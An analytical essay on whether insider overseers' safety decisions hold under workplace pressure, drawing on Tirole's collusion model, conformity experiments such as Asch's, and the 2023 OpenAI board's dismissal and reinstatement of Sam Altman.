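# Oversight by Insiders: Do Safety Decisions Hold When Overseers Must Keep Working with Those They Oversee?

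## What insider overseers are and why their decisions may not last

An embedded overseer checks an organization's work from inside it and must keep working with the people whose work they check. Embedded overseers make many safety decisions. Some are employee directors, who work for a company and sit on its board. Others belong to internal red teams, which attack or look for flaws in their own organization's systems or plans. Aircraft makers employ engineers who certify designs on the regulator's behalf, bank supervisors station examiners inside large banks, and intelligence agencies have used devil's advocates, who argue against the prevailing view whether or not they disagree with it. A recent addition is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to an AI company's systems, staff and documents.

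These people see more than an outsider could. They also need the goodwill of colleagues whose work they may have to stop, which raises a doubt about how long their decisions last. Decision stability means whether an overseer's decision survives pressure. Suppose an internal red team at an AI company concludes that a new model helps too readily with cyberattacks, and rules that the release must wait for a fix. The decision can fail in four ways:

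- Reversed: the chief executive overrules the team and the model ships on schedule.
- Narrowed: "do not release" becomes "release, but switch off one feature".
- Ignored: the report goes into a folder, nobody answers it, and the launch date stands.
- Bypassed: the company releases the model as a "research preview", a category that its rules exempt from red-team review.

The best-known real example of a reversal is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned to the job within a week.

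Overseers sometimes have good reason to change a decision. If new tests show that the red team was wrong, the release should go ahead. A changed decision should be judged by whether evidence or pressure caused the change, which can be hard to tell from outside because people who apply pressure usually also offer arguments. An overseer can also stick to a wrong decision out of stubbornness.

A written veto doesn't guarantee that an overseer's decision will hold either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). They argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A red team that can block a release but must ask the product team for its test results has formal authority but only some real authority.

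### What insiders gain and what they depend on

One argument for insider overseers is that they know more than outsiders. Someone who works near a system every day knows which results look odd and whom to ask about them, while an outside inspector mostly reads what the company hands over. Insiders also see drafts and attend meetings, and colleagues who trust them will mention worries in conversation that they would not put in writing for an inspector.

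Internal audit is a long-established and much-studied form of insider oversight. An internal audit team evaluates a company's risk management and controls, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that each company building the most capable AI models should have one. The team could identify ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett also cites research from other industries linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. I would not rely heavily on those links, since well-run companies may simply be more likely to pay for good auditors.

 

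Schuett lists capture by senior management as one of the limits. An overseer is captured when they gradually come to share or serve the interests of the people they oversee. An insider's position makes this more likely, because the organization pays the insider, decides on promotion, and holds most of the information the insider needs. Checking also becomes slow and unpleasant without the organization's daily cooperation.

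Internal auditors report a good deal of pressure. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed North American heads of internal audit, 494 of them according to a 2015 article in the Journal of Accountancy. Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said that someone had directed them not to do audit work in high-risk areas, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. An instruction to omit or modify narrows a finding, while an instruction to stay out of an area is closer to a bypass because it prevents auditors from finding anything there.

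In a wider survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries, a lower share, 23%, said they had been instructed to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed valid, the trade publication CFO reported. A further 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who also wrote the report on this survey, added the two groups into a "pressure score" of 34%, which counts every refusal to answer as a yes. Both surveys measured instructions received, so they are better evidence that auditors face pressure than that they give in to it.

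Insider overseers also depend on the company for their budgets. In the Internal Audit Foundation's North American survey, *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* (2026), the share of audit functions reporting budget cuts rose from 11% to 19% between 2024 and 2025, while the share reporting increases fell from 34% to 23%. These figures are not evidence of retaliation, but a team whose budget the company can cut has a reason to be selective about which disputes it pursues.

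Posts differ a great deal in how dependent they make the overseer. Five questions, which apply to every case from OpenAI's board to the bank examiners, bring out most of the difference:

1. Who appoints the overseer?
2. Who pays the overseer?
3. Who can remove the overseer?
4. Who else hears the finding?
5. How long does the overseer stay?

Organizations usually try to keep working relationships from weakening oversight in four ways. A firewall is a rule that separates an overseer's pay, promotion, reporting line or information from the people they oversee. A second channel lets bad news reach someone with power without passing through the overseer's own managers. Rotation moves overseers to a new post after a fixed time so that ties do not build up. A cooling-off period bars overseers who leave from working for those they oversaw until a set time has passed.

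### Tirole's model

The economist Jean Tirole published a model in 1986 that shows why a supervisor's reports can lose their value. The working paper that preceded it, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes an organization with three levels. The agent at the bottom does the work. The principal at the top wants the work done well but cannot watch it. The supervisor in the middle produces nothing and is there only to observe the agent and report. Tirole's examples include a shareholder, a manager and a worker, as well as the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a student.

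One of his illustrations resembles safety work. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, but can understate the number. If the principal could see everything that passed between the engineer and the worker, he could easily solve this by paying the engineer a fixed salary whatever the report. The engineer would gain nothing by lying, and the principal could safely tie the worker's pay to the count.

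The difficulty comes from what Tirole calls hidden transfers, which are rewards between agent and supervisor that the principal cannot observe or cannot prove. The worker loses pay when the engineer reports faults, so the worker is willing to reward the engineer for keeping the count low. In the extreme case, where the principal observes only delivery, the two always do better by agreeing on a low count and sharing the proceeds. The supervisor is then useless, and the principal would not hire one. A supervisor is more useful if the principal can also observe some later result that depends on the true quality, because the supervisor's reward can then depend on that result too.

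Tirole expected that most hidden transfers would not be cash. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey of the work that won him that year's Nobel prize in economics, uses "bribe" for any compensation or favour, such as a lucrative job. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may do better with the prospect of a future job than with a secret payment, because hiring friendly regulators in public demonstrates that the firm rewards them. This practice can become an industry norm without any explicit agreement.

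The core of the argument fits in one line. Let G be the agent's gain if bad news stays hidden. The agent can offer the supervisor favours worth kG, where k is a fraction below one, because favours lose value on the way: a discreet kindness is usually worth less to the person who receives it than the same sum in cash. Such losses are a standard assumption in later models of collusion, and Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, offers a foundation for them in a model where capture grows out of repeated dealings. If the principal pays a reward w for reporting the bad news, honest reporting requires

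w ≥ kG.

The principal can therefore pay the overseer more than the favours are worth, which becomes expensive when G is large, or reduce G. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences applies the second option to regulated firms, concluding that weaker financial incentives for the firm can be better when capture is a risk, because they leave it less to protect. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to bonuses, since engineers whose pay does not depend on a launch date have less reason to want the red team quiet.

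### Adding time and the risk of discovery

Tirole also argued that long relationships help such coalitions hold together, and saw in this a reason for consulting firms and for civil servants who move between posts. The one-line condition has no term for time. The extension below adds one, along with a chance of discovery. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not part of Tirole's model and not an estimate from data. The overseer reports if

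w + pF ≥ kG + cT.

In this example, p is the chance that someone else reveals the concealment, F is the penalty the overseer then suffers, c is the monthly harm from strained relations after a report, and T is the number of months the overseer and colleagues will still work together. The starting values are G = 100, k = 0.3, w = 20, p = 0.1, F = 400, c = 4 and T = 24. The first row of the table gives the result for these values, and the other rows change one value at a time.

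| Situation | For reporting: w + pF | For silence: kG + cT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20 + 40 = 60 | 30 + 96 = 126 | Silence |
| T falls to 6 months | 20 + 40 = 60 | 30 + 24 = 54 | Report |
| T back at 24, p rises to 0.35 | 20 + 140 = 160 | 30 + 96 = 126 | Report |
| Starting values, but no favours (k = 0) | 20 + 40 = 60 | 0 + 96 = 96 | Silence |

The last row seems to me the most instructive.

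In this example, an overseer who accepts no favours still keeps quiet, because the prospect of two years of strained relations is enough to deter them. A ban on gifts and future jobs would therefore change nothing. A bigger reward, w, could work, but it would have to rise from 20 to 86.

With these numbers, it is easier to get the overseer to speak by shortening the time, T, or raising the probability of discovery, p. The overseer speaks if T is 7.5 months or less, or if p is above roughly 0.27. A second channel is one way to raise p, but it helps little if the organization's penalty for concealment, F, is small. If F were 100 instead of 400, the overseer would stay silent even if discovery were certain, because silence would lose them 120 and speaking would lose them 126.

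The example also shows a drawback of the insider's main advantage, expertise. The more an overseer knows that nobody else knows, the less likely anyone else is to reveal a concealment, which makes it safer for the overseer to stay silent.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table makes rotation look better than it should. The condition assumes that the overseer has already found the bad news, but a newcomer may not know where to look. Shorter postings make overseers more candid but less knowledgeable, a trade-off that bank supervisors have had to weigh in practice. Also, with the starting values, an overseer on a two-year posting would stay silent for more than sixteen months and then speak, perhaps long after the product had shipped.

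People also act from loyalty or belief, without weighing what they stand to gain or lose. An overseer may come to share colleagues' view of a risk and sincerely see nothing to report, in which case rewards for reporting will have no effect. Experiments on conformity offer evidence on how readily this happens. Lack of time can have a similar effect, since an overseer with too much to review accepts the company's own analysis. This suits both sides, and neither has to do the other a favour. But some people report problems even when, by the formula, it would be irrational to do so.

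Tirole's later work allows for public-spirited motives. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a selfish agent ideally needs tight control or strong incentives, while a public-spirited one should have discretion, and the principal often cannot tell which kind of agent it has. This is a real objection to adding more and more safeguards, because rules that restrain a pliable overseer can also prevent a conscientious one from following up a suspicion that no checklist covers.

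Tirole's model also assumes that the principal always wants the truth. But a board may want the release as badly as the product team does, in which case it has little reason to reward bad news or punish concealment, and may find it convenient if the overseer reports nothing. Even with a board that wants the truth, the inequality covers only whether the overseer reports a finding. A reported finding can still have any of the four outcomes that the red team's ruling could have.

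## Experiments on disagreeing with colleagues

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what people do when they can see that something is true but everyone around them says otherwise. The subjects in these experiments have no salary, manager or launch date to worry about, so they risk only the discomfort of contradicting other people. That discomfort is a mild version of the strained relations that can keep an overseer from speaking up, even one who takes no favours.

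### Asch's lines

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested 123 male students at three colleges (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, 1956). Each subject sat with a group of students who worked for Asch, and everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. The subject answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the rounds in which the group was wrong.

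Subjects varied widely around that average. Of the 123, 29 never gave in and six gave in every time. Most people continued as they had started. When Asch tripled the number of misleading rounds for another 19 subjects, their error rate stayed about the same throughout. This suggests that someone who withstands the first disagreement will often withstand later ones, at least while the pressure stays constant. But Asch had told the majority not to argue, stare or look surprised, and an overseer's colleagues will usually at least argue.

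Asch also varied the number of opponents, as he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents had little further effect.

When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. In one version, the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, and the subjects' error rate still fell to 9%.

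Losing an ally could undo the benefit of having one, depending on how the ally was lost. In one experiment, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and subjects began to yield about as often as people who had been alone from the start. In another, the ally left the room for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose again, but by less. By analogy, a company that persuades one of two overseers to change sides may weaken the other's resistance more than a company that transfers one of them to another team. Directors on OpenAI's board lost an ally in the more damaging way in 2023, when their colleague Ilya Sutskever turned against the dismissal he had voted for.

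### Writing an answer down first

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 New York University students on Asch's task. Each student faced 24 misleading rounds, half with the lines in view and half from memory. Some students sat face to face with the researchers' helpers. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and watched lights that supposedly showed the other students' answers. Some also wrote down their own judgment before learning anyone else's.

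| Setting | What the student did first | Mean errors out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Wrote nothing | 7.08 |
| Face to face | Wrote on unsigned paper | 1.67 |
| Face to face | Signed the paper, to hand in later | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Anonymous | Wrote on a pad, then erased it each round | 3.90 |
| Anonymous | Wrote on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous | Signed the paper, to hand in later | 1.38 |
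| Anonymous, with a prize for accurate groups | Wrote nothing | 12.47 |

Anonymity alone removed about a sixth of the errors. Writing answers on paper first removed 64% to 77%, whether or not students signed the paper. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that answers written in ink felt public even when unsigned. The groups in the table were small (11 to 15 students where the paper gives a number), so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The experiment may understate the value of anonymity, because many students did not realise that the others could not identify their answers.

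The last row matters for how organizations pay overseers. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to every member of the five most accurate groups, which gave each student a reason to answer correctly, but errors doubled. Seven of the 15 students said unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the group, while nobody said this in the version without a prize. A team bonus could therefore weaken an overseer even if the company pays it for accuracy rather than for shipping on time. This is a reason for a firewall around overseers' pay even when nobody has bad motives.

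Early concessions may also make later ones more likely. Students who began with the harder task, judging from memory, made 5.71 errors in total, against 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted this to mean that people become easier to influence once they have given in. If they are right, an overseer's first contested case deserves particular care.

Writing down a judgment first has the drawback of tying people to it. This drawback is hard to see in the line task because people's first judgments were nearly always correct. An overseer's first judgment of a new AI model or an aircraft part will sometimes be wrong, and a written record could make it embarrassing to correct.

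### Replications, and paying for correct answers

Asch's result has held up, though later experiments usually found a smaller effect. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people followed the group on 29% of misleading rounds, ranging from 0% to 60% across experiments. The closest copies of Asch's procedure averaged 25%. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries whose cultures put more weight on the group than on the individual. Bond and Smith noted that people in some of those countries might see public agreement as tactful and open dissent as rude. They excluded experiments in which people wrote down their answers first, so their analysis doesn't test the largest effect in Deutsch and Gerard's results.

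Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern. Each sat with five of the researchers' helpers, who gave wrong answers to six of ten questions about the length of lines. Participants gave the same wrong answers 33% of the time, or 25% of the time if they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Franzen and Mader told PsyPost (*Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, 2023) that they had expected payment to eliminate the effect.

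A franc is a small reward, and a larger one might reduce conformity more, but perhaps only on easy tasks. Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, who offered $20 to the most accurate participants. The offer roughly halved conformity on an easy task, to 15%, and increased it on a difficult one, plausibly because people who badly want the right answer have more reason to rely on others when they cannot see it clearly. Safety judgments are usually more like the difficult task. A reward for honest reporting, as in Tirole's model, works only if the supervisor already knows what is true.

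Franzen and Mader also asked for opinions on Swiss politics. When the group favoured more power for trade unions, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% who were in favour when the group opposed it. Over five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This gap is between people pushed in opposite directions, so it is not comparable with the 33% error rate on lines. It shows that group pressure also works on questions with no measurable answer, and whether a risk is acceptable is often such a question.

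### Yielding in public and being persuaded

People who go along with a group may change only what they say, or they may also change their minds. Deutsch and Gerard drew a related distinction between normative influence, which leads people to conform to what others expect of them, and informational influence, which leads them to treat other people's judgments as evidence. According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real change of opinion that tends to last.

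The difference affects whether anyone reopens a decision. Suppose two members of a red team drop their objections to a release. One still thinks the model is dangerous but wanted the argument to end, and the other now believes the product team's analysis. If another tester reports a similar fault the following week, or somebody holds a private vote, the first member may well revive the objection, while the second will need new evidence. Because both signed the same approval, the organization cannot tell from the signatures alone how firm that approval is.

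Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards and found both kinds of yielding. Some quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. All those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason not to rely on overseers' own accounts of their independence. Some of the subjects who held out came to believe that the majority was correct, but felt obliged to report what they saw. This attitude is useful in an overseer, because a report loses its value if it only repeats what everyone else thinks.

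People can reasonably be persuaded by colleagues, especially when those colleagues reached their views separately. In an invented example, a release is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An overseer judges such cases correctly 90% of the time and an engineer 80% of the time, so the overseer's judgment carries odds of 9 to 1 and each engineer's carries odds of 4 to 1. The overseer thinks the release is unsafe, and three engineers think it is safe.

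- If all three engineers judged independently, the odds that the overseer is right are 9 to 4 × 4 × 4, or 9 to 64. That is a probability of about 12%.
- If two of the engineers simply repeated what the first one said, the odds are 9 to 4, or about 69%.

The overseer is probably wrong in the first case and probably right in the second. Even in the first, a 12% chance of a dangerous release may be a good reason to wait. The two cases sound the same in a meeting, because in both, three people say "safe" one after another.

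The evidence conflicts on how much conformity is only public. When Asch had 14 subjects write their answers while the majority spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5%, which suggests that about two thirds of the conformity had been only public. The anonymous version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests a much smaller share. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the majority learned the subject's answer and those in which it did not. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* identifies two weaknesses in this method. It compares different people, who may differ in how readily they conform, and writing privately while everyone else speaks aloud may itself affect the answers.

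Some influence on opinions does seem to be real and lasting. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. The participants then either discussed the issue face to face or read information that contradicted their view, and were asked again. Of those who discussed it, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite Levitan and Verhulst, who found that changes in political attitudes persisted after people had met a unanimously opposed group.

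### Assigned and sincere dissenters

If one ally helps so much, an organization might try to supply one by appointing a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed dissenter works as well as a sincere one. In an early experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants in groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from the other members but that the experimenters had written in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high award while the others favoured a low one. Participants learned either that the dissenter believed this or that the experimenter had assigned the role. The arguments were identical, so any difference in responses had to come from the dissenter's apparent sincerity.

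Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more thinking, and better thinking, in other people than any of the three. One reason, Nemeth says in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, adds that an appointed advocate has little to gain from pressing hard.

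Devil's advocates can still be useful. The management scholar Michael Roberto and two colleagues gave groups a murder mystery to solve and told one member of some groups to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. According to Roberto (2012), those groups did much better than groups without an advocate. The two findings are compatible because Roberto compared an advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter. Asch also measured whether a lone dissenter holds out, which Nemeth and colleagues did not. Asch's allies freed people to disagree even when the allies were wrong, but his subjects did not know that anyone was playing a part.

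An internal red team falls between a devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter. The company assigns its members to find fault, but they may sincerely believe in the faults they find. Colleagues who dismiss such a finding as "just the red team doing its job" treat a sincere dissenter as a devil's advocate. Intelligence agencies run the same risk when they set up permanent units to argue the other side.

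### Do strangers tell us anything about colleagues?

The main objection to this evidence is that most subjects were students among strangers they would leave within the hour, while overseers must keep working with the same people. Franzen and Mader list this as a limit of their own work. They note that pressure might be stronger among people who know one another, or weaker, because friends might tolerate dissent better.

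Some of the line experiments involved acquaintances. At one of Asch's three colleges, subjects often faced friends they knew they would meet again. Asch thought these subjects were in the strongest conflict, yet their error rate was 33.4%, against 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two colleges, and the differences were not statistically significant. The first college also encouraged independence, which may have offset the effect of friendship. Bond and Smith found little difference between friends and strangers in American studies, although only ten of their 133 experiments used friends or acquaintances. One Japanese experiment in their review found much more conformity among friends, and another found no such difference. Belonging to the same group may matter more than friendship, since people in a Bosnian replication summarised in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* conformed more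 when the majority came from their own group.

Workplace research addresses the objection more directly. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, which would damage relationships they valued. In surveys, many internal auditors reported being told to drop or change a finding. Milliken and colleagues' interviews show that employees may also keep quiet without being told to.

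Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined the unspoken rules that employees apply when deciding whether it is safe to speak. They identified five common beliefs:

- Criticising a project or process will offend the boss who is attached to it.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- Going over the boss's head is disloyal.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
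- Speaking up damages a career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. The second belief is especially harmful in safety work, because early warnings rarely come with solid data. The third can leave even a well-designed second channel unused. People can also bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, so a manager who has never punished anyone for bad news may still not hear it.

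The workplace studies involve lasting relationships, but nobody checked whether the concerns that employees kept to themselves were correct. The laboratory line experiments have an exact measure of who was right, with almost nothing at stake. People held back in both settings, which is reasonably good evidence that the problem is real, but neither kind of study shows how often people withhold a correct safety objection.

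### What this implies for procedure

Having each overseer write down a judgment, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's is the best-supported change and the easiest to make. It protects an overseer who is right from being swayed by the others. It also shows whether the others reached their views separately, which determines how much weight their agreement deserves. Overseers should remain free to change their minds, but they should record why, so that readers can tell whether they were responding to evidence, such as new test results, or to pressure, such as the team's strong feelings.

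A decision should also have at least two overseers. Asch's results suggest that a second overseer helps even when the two disagree about details, but that the benefit can disappear if one of them switches sides. Both should therefore examine the evidence themselves, and managers should not try to persuade them one at a time. If one leaves, the organization should find a replacement before the next contested decision. If nobody sincerely disagrees, appointing a devil's advocate is better than having no dissenter.

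The evidence for private votes is weaker. Hiding answers made a large difference in Asch's small experiment but no significant difference across the studies Bond and Smith collected. Privacy may work better when combined with written reasons. The Delphi method has people submit anonymous judgments and reasons over several rounds, and Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls it a secret ballot plus reasons. Collins cites a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups outperformed a simple pooling of individual estimates in 12 of 14 studies. Those studies compared the accuracy of groups, but an overseer may also need protection from the people who lose the vote. In a team of three, colleagues can often guess who cast the only vote against a release. The ballots should therefore go to someone outside the team, who can pass on the objection without revealing the count.

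## Employee directors: OpenAI's board in 2023 and directors elected by staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, so shareholders could not vote directors out. A simple majority of the board could dismiss Altman.

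As a director, Sutskever had to judge his own boss. Most of the evidence about how he did this comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026, days before a jury rejected the suit, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He spoke under oath, but he was describing events from roughly two years earlier, owned a large stake in OpenAI, and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers.

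### How the dismissal came about

Sutskever considered replacing Altman for at least a year before he acted. He said in the deposition that he was waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after several directors had left in quick succession.

Altman had some say in who would replace them. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published excerpts from the depositions of Toner and McCauley. Toner said that Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and generally proposed people with startup backgrounds instead. In April 2023 Altman and Brockman also suggested that D'Angelo step down. Altman cited a conflict of interest because Quora sold a product that used several companies' AI models. But the directors had already agreed that only training rival models would count as a serious conflict. Toner suspected that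 the two men wanted an excuse to remove a director who had started to take oversight seriously.

Sutskever did not always side with the outside directors either. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He talked with Altman about her possibly leaving the board, and at one point supported her departure.

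That autumn Sutskever was also telling the outside directors about Altman's conduct, and they asked him for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He believed the board should dismiss Altman.

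The memo served as an improvised second channel, and it worked.

### From 16 to 22 November

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board.

They announced the decision on Friday 17 November, writing that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, appeared to have had no warning. Brockman resigned within hours, and several other important employees followed.

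Over the weekend the directors negotiated over Altman's possible return, while executives told them that OpenAI would not survive without him. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. On Sunday 19 November they announced they stood by the dismissal and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Murati had been working to bring Altman back, and at about 2:30 on Monday morning she texted him that things looked "directionally very bad" for his return.

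Early on Monday 20 November, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board seemed close to resigning because Sutskever had signed the staff's petition. The signatories threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless the whole board, including Sutskever, resigned. Sutskever also wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023). At that point more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. The total later passed 700, out of a workforce that later reports put at about 770.

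Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Sutskever's working relationships did not recover after he changed sides. He kept his job at first but left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded the long-term safety team he had helped to lead. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a lawyer for OpenAI told the court that Sutskever had remained estranged from Altman and Brockman.

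### A judgment about candour

The board said publicly that it dismissed Altman because it could not rely on what he told it. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the new board and concluded that the public statement had accurately described the old board's reasons. According to OpenAI's account of that review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development.

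Safety did come into it indirectly. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a review by the joint safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft.
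- He did not tell directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misreported McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He wrongly said that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

These are the directors' allegations, though other people's accounts support some of them. Toner later learned that only one of the three enhancements had been approved, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account. Murati testified that Altman had not told her the truth about the legal department's view, as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

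If the allegations are correct, Altman misled the board that oversaw him about whether other checks had taken place. A board has good reason to treat that as serious even if every product turns out to be harmless. But the case offers little evidence of how a board would fare if it halted a specific release because of a specific danger. Staff might accept that decision more easily because they could examine the danger themselves, or they might resist it just as strongly if the release mattered to them.

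### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever said in the deposition that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He gave the trial court the same reason, saying "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", as quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. This fits his public message of 20 November 2023, in which he wrote that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and wanted to reunite it. That message deserves more weight than the later testimony because he wrote it before any lawsuit.

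He had reason for this fear. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to leave. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had already estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The estimate suggests that Lightcap took the threat seriously, though it was far from a completed deal.

Pressure from colleagues is harder to assess. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet that weekend and at first did not know about the employee revolt or Microsoft's plans. This counts against the idea that public criticism wore him down. But he was present when executives told the board that the company would be destroyed, and by Monday he knew about the petition.

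The two explanations overlap, because the company would collapse only if his colleagues left. In Asch's experiments, the group's unanimous answer had no effect on the lengths of the lines, but at OpenAI each new signature made the predicted collapse more likely. Even a director who didn't care what his colleagues thought of him would have had to take 700 signatures into account.

Money is a third possible motive. Sutskever said "I was not concerned" when asked whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity. His lawyer told him not to say what the stake was worth. Heath infers from the gap between Lightcap's two estimates that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time. By May 2026, Sutskever valued his holding at about $7 billion. Someone with that much to lose might give the same answer whether or not it was true, and might not know his own motives.

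Sutskever held the same shares on 16 November, when he voted to dismiss Altman, so owning them did not stop him from acting. But he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, so he may have seen no danger to his shares until after the vote, and a great deal by the following Monday. The evidence does not show whether he signed the petition to save the company or to save his stake in it, since signing served both aims.

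Much of the memo relied on what Murati had told him. He had not checked her account with several of the people it concerned, including Lightcap and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive whose legal advice was in dispute. He said it "didn't occur" to him. One section dealt with GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, but he admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

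Sutskever reversed his vote, but when a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he answered "No." At the trial he still defended the reasons for the dismissal, arguing that a company cannot reach a great goal when executives lack correct information. Deutsch and Gerard's students seldom gave way once they had written down their answers. Writing the memo may have had a similar effect on what Sutskever believed, though it did not keep him from changing his vote.

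Weak evidence probably also made the decision difficult to defend in public. Murati could best have vouched for the memo's contents, but hers was the first signature on the petition.

Sutskever also said that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. At the trial he added that its legal advice "wasn't very good". WilmerHale also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. This haste helps to explain why the company was so unprepared, but it does not by itself explain why Sutskever changed sides when the other three directors, who had taken part in the same process, did not.

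Sutskever may also have had a motive that he did not mention. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Toner disputes his account. If his account is right, by the end of the weekend he had to choose between Altman's return and a future for OpenAI that he disliked, a choice he had not faced when he voted.

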